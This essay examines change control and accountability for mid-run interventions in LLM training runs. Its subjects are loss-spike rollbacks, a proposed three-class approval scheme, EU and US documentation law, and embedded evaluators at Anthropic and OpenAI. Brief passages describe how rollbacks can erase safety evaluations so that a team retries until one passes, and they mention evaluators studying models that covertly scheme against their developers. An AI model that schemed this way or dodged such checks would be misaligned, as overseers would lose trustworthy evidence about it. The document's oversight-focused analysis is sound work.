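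There is good evidence that long loss spikes harm a model while they last. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that they can push test results close to random guessing, while spikes of a few steps have minimal impact. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for K2-65B, an earlier model in the same family as K2-V2 and K2-Horizon. They call most of its spikes benign because clipping can keep the updates small. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps and included steps with small gradients, which clipping does not reduce. The team found these spikes destructive in its evaluations and rolled the run back, as it later did for wide spikes in *K2-V2*.

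The evidence that spikes cause lasting harm is weaker. In *PolyPythias*, the only two runs with unusual final accuracy, both with 410 million weights, were also the only two with loss spikes. If spikes and accuracy were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the same two of the ten runs at that size had both. But one underlying fault may have caused both the spikes and the poor accuracy, because Van der Wal and colleagues found that the weight statistics in these runs had become abnormal long before the scores fell.

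We also can't tell from these two runs how well a rollback works, because a rollback removes the affected steps from the accepted trajectory. Measuring its lasting effect would require a second run without the intervention, and developers seldom do one at full size. Marin came close when it trained the last stage of its 32-billion-parameter model twice, but it changed several things at once. After Marin added QK-Norm to the same model, the loss recovered within a few hundred steps, but a model that had QK-Norm from the start might still have behaved differently in other ways.

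### Paired checkpoints

LLM360, the project behind K2-65B, published material that allows a partial comparison. The training run had two major loss spikes. Engineers let each one continue for a while, saving checkpoints, and then returned to a checkpoint from before the spike. According to LLM360's model card, *k2 loss spikes*, the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, and the second began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight. The project released each spike checkpoint along with the corresponding one from the normal run.

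K2-65B's main training stage covered 1.4 trillion tokens and had 360 checkpoints, or one every 3.9 billion tokens. If the checkpoint counts in the model card refer to these regular checkpoints, the first spike branch ran for about 132 billion tokens and the second for about 31 billion.

Researchers can use the pairs to find out which abilities a spike damages first, whether some recover before others, and which layers change most. They can also look for damage that doesn't show up in the loss. It would be direct evidence of a lasting mark, at least over the length of the branch, if the loss on the spike branch came back down but the model still answered certain questions worse.

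The pairs can't show what the damaged model would have become by the end of training. Finding out would require continuing the first spike branch from about checkpoint 194 to checkpoint 360, another 650 billion tokens, or 46% of the main stage. The pairs also can't show whether the repaired model is as good as one that never had a spike, because the "normal" member of each pair itself came from a rollback. Successive pairs from one branch share most of their history, so dozens of checkpoints still provide evidence from only two spikes.

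Researchers could run a better experiment on smaller models by copying a checkpoint several times, applying the intervention to half of the copies, and training all of them to the end with different data orders. Because the copies share their early training, differences of a few tenths of a point might be detectable. However, the result might not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

Until someone does such experiments, the lack of reported harm from interventions is weak reassurance. Suppose that a developer starts with a 30% suspicion that a change did lasting harm, and that its tests raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests have only a 20% chance of detecting real harm and find nothing, the suspicion should fall to

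(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

With tests that detect real harm 90% of the time, the same clean result would reduce it to about 4%.

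## How changes to a run could be controlled

Tests on a finished model are a weak way to find out whether a change during training did harm. A team can learn more by deciding what each change should achieve before making it, and checking afterwards whether it did. Change control is a procedure for doing this. Someone proposes a change, someone assesses it, a person with authority approves or rejects it, and the team records the decision and checks the result.

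Version control and logging are only part of controlling changes to a run. Version control software such as Git stores each version of a file, along with who changed it and when. A log stores what happened during the run, such as the loss and gradient size at each step. Both preserve information about a change, but neither requires anyone to justify it beforehand or check afterward that it worked.

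The final check matters because version control can hold corrected code while a run still reads old data. This happened with Marin's 32-billion-weight model, and only an inspection of the data itself would have revealed the leaked mathematics questions. Marin's filter on updates was also off by accident. A log can show that the filter was off, but establishing that this was an accident requires a record of what the team had decided.

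### The process-safety rule

Chemical plants in the United States have worked under compulsory change control since the 1990s. The rule applies to sites that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. Its text is in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Employers need written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and working methods. Before any such change, they have to consider:

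- its technical basis;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes it requires to operating procedures;
- the time period it needs;
- who has to authorise it.

The employer must also train the affected workers before the plant restarts and update the plant's documents. If the change is large enough to alter the technical documentation, the employer must do a safety review before start-up that includes checking that the equipment matches its design specification.

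The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. A worker can therefore skip the procedure when replacing a worn valve with another that meets the same specification. OSHA (2006), the federal workplace safety agency, confirmed in a letter to a consultant that the employer doesn't need to keep a file proving that such a replacement was in kind. The employer must still keep its information about the equipment complete, including replacement parts.

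This exemption works only if someone has written a good specification, which for a training run is the run plan. If JetBrains's plan for Mellum 2 had specified only the batch size, the move from 32 machines to 16 would have counted as a replacement in kind. If the plan had also specified how many portions of a batch each GPU processes, the move would have counted as a change, because that number doubled and altered the load-balancing penalty.

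Employers must keep records of changes to chemicals and equipment for the life of the process. OSHA explains that anyone planning a later change needs to know the original design and every change made to it since, especially where staff turnover is high. By the same reasoning, a developer should keep the records of a training run for as long as anyone uses the model or trains new models from it.

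A bad change at a chemical plant can kill people on the site within minutes, while a bad change to a training run usually wastes computing. Any wider harm comes later, when people use the model. Most changes to a run can therefore follow a lighter procedure than changes at a chemical plant, but those that could affect the safety of the finished model deserve more care.

### Changes approved in advance

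Makers of medical devices have a different problem. They retrain the models in their devices as new data arrives, and it would be slow to apply to the regulator again for every significant update. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get a set of future changes authorised together with the device. The plan has three parts:

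1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether a person or a program will do so.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that each change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

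The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Otherwise, it could repeat the test until the change passed by luck. The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that a series of small losses doesn't go unnoticed. For example, five updates that each lower a score by 1% lower it by almost 5% in total.

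The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes. Altering the plan generally requires a new application, and significant changes outside the plan will probably need one too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device, but it does not have to make the changes that the plan allows.

A training run needs both these plans and a rule like the one in process safety. The plans, like the rules of an adaptive clinical trial, work only for changes that people can foresee. The process-safety rule also covers unforeseen changes, because it specifies questions to answer about any change instead of listing the changes in advance.

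### Three classes of change

The classes in the table are a proposal, not an established standard. They apply both regulators' ideas to training runs, though neither regulator wrote its rules for that purpose.

| Class | What it includes | Approval | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine restart | Resuming from the latest checkpoint with everything restored; replacing a failed machine with one of the same type | None | Automatic comparison with the logged loss |
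| 2. Contingency rule | Changes that a rule in the run plan prescribes | Once, before launch | A preset test after each use, and a limit on use |
| 3. Fresh approval | All other interventions, and decisions to leave a known fault in place | Each time, before the change | A change record with its own preset test |

**Routine restarts.** A restart belongs in class 1 only if the run continues as before. The faults that Wen and colleagues found in Amazon's training software show that a team can't assume it does.

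A program can test for such faults after every crash. The log usually contains some steps that the run completed after its latest checkpoint. When the run repeats those steps, the program can compare the new losses with the old ones. In Amazon's case, a tolerance of 0.1% would have caught the fault and let normal restarts through. Other teams would first have to measure how much their own runs vary.

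**Contingency rules.** A rule in class 2 needs a limit on its use as well as a threshold and a response. For the largest K2-Horizon run, such a rule could have looked like this:

- If the robust z-score of the loss stays above 5 for ten consecutive steps, resume from the last checkpoint before the first of them.
- After three failures from the same checkpoint, go back 4,000 steps.
- If the run fails again, or if the rule has discarded 13,500 steps in total (3% of pre-training), stop and ask for approval.

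These numbers are illustrative. A z-score, unlike the fixed thresholds of the K2-Horizon monitor, needs no retuning when a change in the data mixture shifts the loss. Altering the rule would be a class 3 change, just as altering an FDA plan generally requires a new application.

**Class 3 changes need fresh approval.** They include new optimizers, new learning rates that no rule prescribes, and improvised rollbacks. They also include decisions to leave a known fault in place, such as the duplicates in Mellum 2's data, because these too affect what the model learns.

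### What moves a change into a higher class

New data should always need fresh approval. A contingency rule can adjust the shares of sources the team has already examined, but it can't ensure that an unfamiliar source is free of test questions or harmful text. Data that makes up a small share of the mixture can still have a large effect. Marin's leaked test questions were a tiny part of its data but seem to have lowered one test score considerably.

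Architecture changes also belong in class 3, because earlier experiments may no longer apply to the altered network. The FDA asks for a specific justification of each architecture change during retraining, and it counts changes to training settings as architecture changes.

A rollback that discards a safety evaluation should move up as well, even if a contingency rule prescribes it. Suppose that a developer tests a checkpoint for dangerous capabilities and a loss spike then sends the run back to an earlier point. The tested checkpoint is now on an erased branch. If the result was reassuring, the developer has to repeat the evaluation on the new branch before relying on it. If the result was worrying, it remains important evidence, because the two branches share most of their training. Someone has to make sure that the developer keeps the result. Otherwise, a team could discard branches until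 one passed. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Some changes make later mistakes harder to detect or undo, such as switching off a monitor or filter, or deleting the only checkpoint from before a change. Teams routinely delete older checkpoints, so for each change they should record which checkpoint to return to and exempt it from deletion.

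A combination of changes can need approval even if each change alone would not. At step 160,000, Marin began to lower the learning rate of its 32-billion-weight model, switched the data mixture and adopted AdamC, a version of the optimizer that adjusts weight decay. Assessing each change separately would have missed any effect they had on one another. Combining changes can also make their effects hard to separate, as when Arcee made six at once and could not tell which of them had stabilised training.

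### A change record for QK-Norm

The table shows what a completed class 3 record could have looked like when Marin added QK-Norm to its partly trained model. Entries marked "Marin" come from Marin's account of the run, and the others are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Add QK-Norm to all 64 attention layers at step 80,000; keep the trained weights; warm up the learning rate over 1,000 steps | Marin |
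| Class | 3, because the architecture changes | Illustrative |
| Trigger | Growing instability from about step 70,000; by step 80,000, spikes that the safeguards could not prevent | Marin |
| Alternatives tried | Tighter clipping, a filter on large updates, skipped updates, a rebuilt optimizer state, Muon | Marin |
| Evidence for | Reports from the OLMo team and Google DeepMind that QK-Norm protects large models against spikes | Marin |
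| Evidence against | Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it | Marin |
| Expected effect | One jump in the loss, recovery by the end of the warm-up, then no lasting spikes | Illustrative |
| Checks before restart | The old matrices load unchanged, the 16,384 new factors are present, and the filter on updates is on | Illustrative |
| Test for success | Average loss over steps 82,001–83,000 at most 1% above its average over the 1,000 steps before step 70,000; no spike longer than ten steps before step 90,000 | Illustrative |
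| Point of return | The checkpoint at step 80,000, with its optimizer state, exempt from deletion | Step from Marin; the rest illustrative |
| If the test fails | Stop, go back to step 80,000 and open a new record | Illustrative |
| Approver | A named person who did not propose the change | Illustrative |
| Evaluations to repeat | Loss on held-out text, the standard tests, and any safety evaluations of earlier checkpoints | Illustrative |
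| Result | Loss recovered after about 10 billion tokens; spikes disappeared | Marin |

The first part of the test for success starts 1,000 steps after the warm-up ends, because a low learning rate makes the loss look better than it is. The second part lasts until step 90,000 because the rebuilt optimizer state had also seemed to work for a few thousand steps. The whole trial covers

10,000 steps × 33.55 million tokens ≈ 336 billion tokens,

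or about 5% of the training behind the finished model. If the change passes, none of this is wasted. If it fails, the team loses at most that much and can still return to the saved checkpoint. That checkpoint should take up about 384 gigabytes, which is cheap to keep.

The checks before restart correspond to the chemical plant's review before start-up. Such a check could have caught the filter that Marin switched off by mistake.

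A reviewer might also have noticed that the list of alternatives omits a lower learning rate, and could have asked for a short trial of one before the team changed the architecture. Marin would probably still have adopted QK-Norm, but it would have had better evidence that the change was necessary.

### What teams do now

Marin's written guidelines for experiments already contain much of this procedure. Under them, Marin opens a public issue (a discussion page on GitHub) for each experiment and assigns it to one person. The issue describes the change, the model sizes, the measurements and a hypothesis about the outcome, which serves as a preregistration. The developer then submits the code with the result of a very small test and a dry run that estimates the cost of the full experiment, so another developer can see the estimate before approving the experiment. After the run, the team adds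 the results to the same issue. Marin wants an AI agent to eventually help enforce the guidelines.

The guidelines set no separate procedure for changing a run already under way. In practice, Marin used the same system for its 32-billion-weight model, with issues for the main run, the safeguards, the rebuilt optimizer state, Muon and QK-Norm. The very small test is less useful for such changes because it can expose broken code but not a fault that takes 70,000 steps to develop.

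Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a public index of this work. Many of its entries have a one-line conclusion, and several of these are negative. For example, three trials of reformatted text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site brought no major improvement over the control. The index lists only experiments with at least one run or report, so readers can't tell from it how often a reviewer stopped a proposal before it ran.

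The K2 Team publishes much more about what happened during its runs. With *K2-Horizon*, it released 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs, the data and the code. *K2-Horizon* also describes the three commands that the team's engineers use to launch a run, stop it cleanly, and relaunch it from the most recent valid checkpoint. These records help outsiders reconstruct the course of training, but they are logging rather than change control, because a log of the loss doesn't show who approved a rollback or what other options that person considered.

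Other developers have described separate parts of a control procedure, such as ByteDance's checks that faster code reproduces the old loss, Microsoft AI's scaling ladder and the test steps that Foreman's team ran after merging outside code. These practices test whether a change works, but they do not specify who may approve a change that affects the model's behaviour.

### The cost of idle hardware

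One objection to change control is that GPUs cost money while people deliberate. Suppose that a review takes four hours, that all 2,048 GPUs of a cluster stand idle in the meantime, and that each costs $2 per hour. The review then costs

2,048 GPUs × 4 hours × $2 ≈ $16,400

plus the reviewers' time. That is about 0.2% of the cost of an 80-day run on the same cluster. Twenty such reviews would cost about $328,000 and delay the model by more than three days.

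If a bad change typically wastes three days (72 hours) of training, a four-hour review saves more training time than it uses if more than one in 18 reviews prevents such a change. The price of a GPU doesn't change this result, because it affects the cost of the review and the cost of the wasted training equally.

The hardware doesn't always have to stand idle during a review. If the run is still making progress, it can continue with its old settings. If it isn't, the team can use the cluster to test the proposed change. Rules written before launch also reduce the number of reviews.

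A run can also lose time when there is no set procedure. Repeatedly resuming the largest K2-Horizon run from step 200,500 may have taken about 20 hours. Three attempts followed by a four-hour review would have taken about five and a half hours, though the reviewers would still have had to choose a rollback that worked.

The process-safety rule in the eCFR requires plants to specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. Similarly, an engineer on night duty should be free to stop a run or resume it from the latest checkpoint without asking anyone. The engineer should need approval only to continue with a change to the run.

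### Research that nobody can specify in advance

Developers may object that they don't know at launch which changes they will need. Marin used a learning-rate schedule with repeated decays for its 8-billion-weight model partly to keep this freedom. It wrote in its retrospective that it could train at a high learning rate without needing to "pre-register cooldowns".

This is a good argument against a run plan that allows no new ideas, but a weaker one against change control. Change control only requires a team to give its reasons and choose a test before making a change, so the team can still use an idea it had that morning. Marin's own guidelines call for a hypothesis before each experiment but don't fix the next experiment in advance.

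Marin's schedule makes such tests easier. For the first 200,000 steps, Marin briefly lowered the learning rate every 10,000 steps, which let the project measure the model's performance without the noise of a high rate. A team could approve a change after one measurement and judge its effect at the next.

When nobody can predict what a change will do, the team can record the effect as unknown, but it should still specify what result would make it reverse the change. If it can't name one, it has no way to tell whether the change failed.

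### Approval as a formality

Requiring approval does little if the approver agrees to everything. Approvers are likely to do so when they have too many changes to review, lack the time or knowledge to assess them, or depend on the person who proposes them. Change control can then be worse than having none, because a signature suggests that someone has examined the change.

Reserving class 3 for consequential decisions helps with the first problem. The largest K2-Horizon run had 43 rollbacks in all, and 30 restarts in mid-training alone. If each of these needed a signature, approval would soon become routine. Under the contingency rule above, engineers would need to approve only those that exceeded its limits.

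Audits can reveal whether people follow the procedure. OSHA expects employers to audit a representative number of their change procedures. If 10% of a team's restart records are faulty, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. A run may have only a dozen or so class 3 changes, so an auditor can read the records of all of them. The strongest evidence that people aren't following the procedure would be a change that failed its preset test but stayed in the run.

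A very small team, such as the one that trained Marin 32B, may have nobody independent to ask about a change. Outsiders who followed that run in public partly filled the gap with advice. Such open discussion can improve a team's assessment, but the team is still responsible for the decision.

### Repairs that people put off

If changing a run takes paperwork and leaving it alone takes none, engineers may tolerate faults they should fix. They may also split a large change into several small ones that need no approval, or describe an improvised repair as a routine restart. The legal consequences of departing from an FDA plan make sense for a medical device already treating patients, but similarly severe penalties inside a training team would make these problems worse by giving people a reason to hide what they did.

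Requiring engineers to record a decision to leave a known fault in place removes part of this incentive, because they then have to justify inaction as well. Temporary approval can also help. The process-safety rule requires companies to consider how long a change needs to last. Similarly, a team could allow an urgent repair for 2,000 steps while the review continues, then return the run to its saved checkpoint if nobody has confirmed the change.

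A preset test can also speed up a repair by showing early that the previous one has failed. After tighter clipping failed to stop the spikes, Marin trained for almost 16,000 steps, or about 530 billion tokens, before adding its next safeguard, the filter on updates. If Marin had decided in advance that spikes after another 3,000 steps would count as failure, it would have had a reason to look for another remedy much sooner. It might still have waited, since the loss was recovering quickly from each spike.

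## Who answers for a change and what the law requires to be recorded

A change record names the person who approved a change to a run, but this has little effect unless somebody can later ask that person for reasons and act on the answer. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

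Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In a training run, the engineer on call answers to the person who leads the run, who answers to executives, and the company answers to its board, regulators and the courts. People who read a public training log are a weaker forum, because they can ask questions and criticise but can't impose much beyond embarrassment.

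A log alone therefore makes nobody accountable. The K2 Team's published logs show when a run went back to an earlier checkpoint, but no one has a duty to tell a reader why. Accountability also differs from blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that a person who causes harm through a faulty action should almost always be accountable for it. But an organisation can also hold someone accountable who did nothing wrong, because of their position or because they can explain what happened.

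### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and returned to it as one of Cooper's co-authors. In her analysis, the problem arises because no one in a company makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate parts of a program, programs depend on other people's programs, and hardware also affects the result.

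A training run has all of these levels, and mid-run changes add another difficulty, because the decisions are spread over months. Consider an invented case:

1. In March, a data team adds a new collection of chemistry texts to the mixture. It checks the texts for leaked test questions but not for dangerous content.
2. In April, a safety team runs an expensive test on a checkpoint and finds no dangerous knowledge of chemistry.
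3. Two nights later, the loss spikes. The engineer on call sends the run back to a point before the tested checkpoint, which is now on an erased branch.
4. The run lead approves the rollback and lets training continue without ordering a new test.
5. In August, an executive approves the model's release, partly on the strength of the April result.

After release, the model gives a user dangerous instructions of the kind the test was meant to detect.

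| Person | What they can explain | What they may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the data team | Where the texts came from and how the team checked them | That nobody else would check them for dangerous content |
| On-call engineer | Why the run went back to that checkpoint | That a safety result depended on the discarded branch |
| Run lead | Why training continued | What the new texts contained |
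| Executive | What evidence supported the release | That the evidence came from a discarded branch |

Each person involved contributed, and each can point to something that another person should have done. Thompson preferred to judge each individual by what they contributed, with ignorance and compulsion as possible excuses. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because this ignores what they could have known or prevented. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because this treats careless and careful members alike.

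Ignorance is a weaker excuse for people who could easily have found out. The engineer in the example had minutes to act at night, and nothing on the screen linked the checkpoint to a safety test. The run lead had days, and could also have had the software mark tested checkpoints. Much of the responsibility therefore belongs to the run lead, although the engineer took the step that made the test result out of date. If every rollback past a safety evaluation had required fresh approval, someone with time to consider the question would have made the decision.

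### Bugs and automatic decisions

Nissenbaum also described how people excuse errors by calling them bugs, as if no one could have prevented them. Cooper and colleagues add that statistical models make this excuse more plausible, because some of their errors are unavoidable. They also note that better tools can turn an unavoidable error into a negligent one.

When Meta trained OPT-175B, its engineers had few published accounts of loss spikes and other instability at that scale to learn from. A team that leaves out QK-Norm today and then loses weeks to growing attention scores has less of an excuse, because several developers have described the problem and the remedy. It still has some excuse, because trial runs can mislead a careful team, as they did at Marin.

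Nissenbaum also lists the habit of blaming the computer as a barrier. A program can't answer for anything, so if a monitor sends a run back to the wrong checkpoint, the forum has to question the people who set its thresholds or left it running. The same applies when AI agents search for the cause of a fault and propose a repair, as in the pilot runs by SII and Xinxu AI. The person who approves the repair answers for the approval. If that person had no practical way to check the agents' evidence, whoever designed the procedure should answer for that.

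### Signing for choices made months earlier

An executive who approves a model's release usually took no part in the decisions an engineer made on a night shift several months earlier, and some of the engineers may have left by the time of release. The executive could be asked to answer for two things, but it is reasonable to expect a full answer for only one of them.

The executive can't give the engineer's reasons firsthand. Without a record made at the time, any explanation is a reconstruction, and people may present a lucky guess as a plan. But the executive can answer for the decision to rely on the run. That includes whether anyone listed the interventions, whether any of them failed its test but stayed in, and whether the safety results come from the accepted trajectory.

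Similarly, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. They certify that they have reviewed the report, are responsible for the internal controls behind it and have evaluated whether those controls work. They can do this without having made the thousands of entries in the accounts themselves. An executive could make the same kind of statement about a training run, as long as the company has controls to evaluate.

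If no such controls exist, the executive should still be accountable, but for releasing a model without being able to find out how their own company made it. That may be defensible for a small model with little potential for harm, but less so for one that needs expensive safety tests.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed duties to document training. Providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, this documentation must cover the design of the training process, the methods used, the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", the training data and the amount of computing.

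It doesn't mention changes during a run. Nothing in its wording limits design choices to those made before launch, however, and a provider can hardly describe the training process correctly if it leaves out a change that shaped the model. On this reading, the following would belong in the documentation:

- Marin's addition of QK-Norm after 42% of training, with the failed remedies as part of the reasons;
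- the K2 Team's second data mixture for its largest model;
- Arcee's document buffer, if the company considered it important enough to be a key choice.

An ordinary restart would not belong there. A single rollback probably wouldn't either, although a decision to discard a trillion tokens and train the last stage again might. The provider decides what counts as "key", at least until a regulator or court disagrees.

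The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to meet these duties, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its transparency chapter provides a standard *Model Documentation Form*, with an entry for the main stages of training. The form is too short for a history of the run. It recommends 100 to 300 words for several entries. The largest K2-Horizon run had 43 rollbacks, so 300 words would leave about seven for each.

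A company that signs the code gives businesses that build on its model some items without waiting for a request. Items meant for regulators go to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only after the AI Office requests them and states its legal basis and purpose. An official would therefore need some reason to ask about a change before knowing that it had happened.

The public gets a separate summary of the content used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its purposes include helping copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise their rights. For this, they need to know which texts the developer used, but not when. Two runs could therefore have identical summaries even if they used the same texts in a different order and produced noticeably different models.

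**Open models.** The Act exempts free and open-source models from the technical documentation requirement unless they pose "systemic risk". Marin's 32-billion-weight model would very likely qualify, so the law would require little documentation for one of the best-documented training runs in the world. Closed developers must write the documentation but need not publish it.

### Counting discarded training

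The strictest EU duties apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes such risk if the cumulative computing used for training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of active weights by the number of tokens and by six. For Marin's 32-billion-weight model this gives

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 6.437 × 10¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴,

well below the threshold. That sum covers only the accepted trajectory. Marin also discarded a final stage of 1.07 trillion tokens, which adds another 17%.

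The Act's wording doesn't settle whether such training counts. One recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, includes computing for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". An erased branch was started with that intention, which favours counting it. But its updates are not in the finished weights, and the threshold is supposed to indicate how capable a model is. A cautious provider would count everything, because all of it appears on the computing bill anyway.

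Counting discarded training rarely changes whether a run reaches the 10²⁵-operation threshold. If a run discards 17% as much training as it keeps, counting the discarded part changes the result only if the kept part used between about 8.6 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Most rollbacks in published runs discarded far less.

Decisions about the length of a run can matter more, because a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. With a warmup–stable–decay schedule, a team may decide to extend training when the run is nearly over, and that decision could start the two-week period. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and they count later changes by the same provider as part of that life, not as a new model with separate documentation.

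### California and New York

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report summarising those assessments with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

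None of this amounts to a history of the training run. A loss spike or a forgotten dataset is not a critical safety incident under the law, which reserves that term for events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Changes to a run would appear in the public report only if the developer considered them relevant to catastrophic risk. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about such risks, so a company could violate it by citing a safety test from an erased branch as if the test described the released model.

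SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only keeps a pre-training run going may not be covered, even though they may be the first to know about a concealed change.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's model after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

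| Law | Position in December 2026 | Computing threshold | Information about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Process, key choices and reasons, data, computing |
| SB 53 (California) | Took effect in January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessments; no history of the run |
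| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California |

The EU dates follow the timetable in the original Act, which gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

Illinois has gone further in one respect, because its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An auditor can act as a forum in Bovens's sense, at least for the questions the law covers. The law would cover a company's record-keeping for mid-run changes only if the company had promised in its published framework to keep proper records of them.

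### What closed developers disclose

Companies that keep their weights private usually describe a new model in a system card, a document about its abilities, its risks and the tests behind its release. These documents cover training only briefly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious actors, and some, "like compute or training information", because it is commercially sensitive.

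Developers rarely admit to unplanned changes, but some have. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, describes early versions that were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model. The company attributed this partly to accidentally leaving out a fine-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning is part of post-training, but the fault resembles the filter that Marin switched off by mistake, because both teams continued training without something they believed was there.

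The admission explains the behaviour and helps readers better judge the company's later tests. They would need the company's internal records to learn how the omission happened and whether it could happen again. Anthropic noticed this fault because it produced behaviour that testers could see. An omission that only made the model slightly worse at something nobody tested would probably never appear in a system card, so the absence of admitted errors in a card is little evidence that the run went as planned.

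### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, as a partial substitute for public disclosure. They would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators could observe models during training and follow the decisions that govern how the company builds them. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see.

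Under an arrangement announced in October, Anthropic gives six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, which helps METR learn reasons that nobody wrote down. This is almost exactly the access that someone would need to reconstruct a mid-run change, but whether METR can open the logs of a pre-training run depends partly on whether the risk-assessment teams can.

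Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including information about model architectures. A public account of a change like Marin's addition of QK-Norm would fall into that category. METR could say that Anthropic had removed something and whether it thought the removal was justified, but not what had been removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can limit what readers can check in an outside assessment. The study examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the history of a training run. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could accelerate other developers.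 METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have more reason to check METR's interpretation but can't do so.

OpenAI's programme is more limited and more specific. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) introduces four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

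| Organisation | Subject | Access related to training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, "training intervention records" |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, samples of the model's attempts, monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
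| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of what happens inside the model |

The entry for Apollo may not show who can see mid-run changes, because "training intervention" has another common meaning. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the interventions from its earlier work with OpenAI are training methods designed to prevent scheming, or covert misbehaviour by a model. The records could therefore describe attempts to improve the model's conduct and contain nothing about learning rates or rollbacks. They are still likely to be useful, because Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and a late change of data or reward could be the reason it did.

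METR's access covers one reinforcement learning run. Transluce examines tests done after post-training and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire comes closest to watching training as it happens, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. An engineer's decision to resume a pre-training run from an old checkpoint could easily fall outside all four assignments.

Conversations with employees might fill the gap, but Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar it from publishing information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

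### Whether an embedded evaluator is a forum

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Earlier assessments give some support to the point about staffing. METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 had one person working for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that in a later investigation of an incident at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

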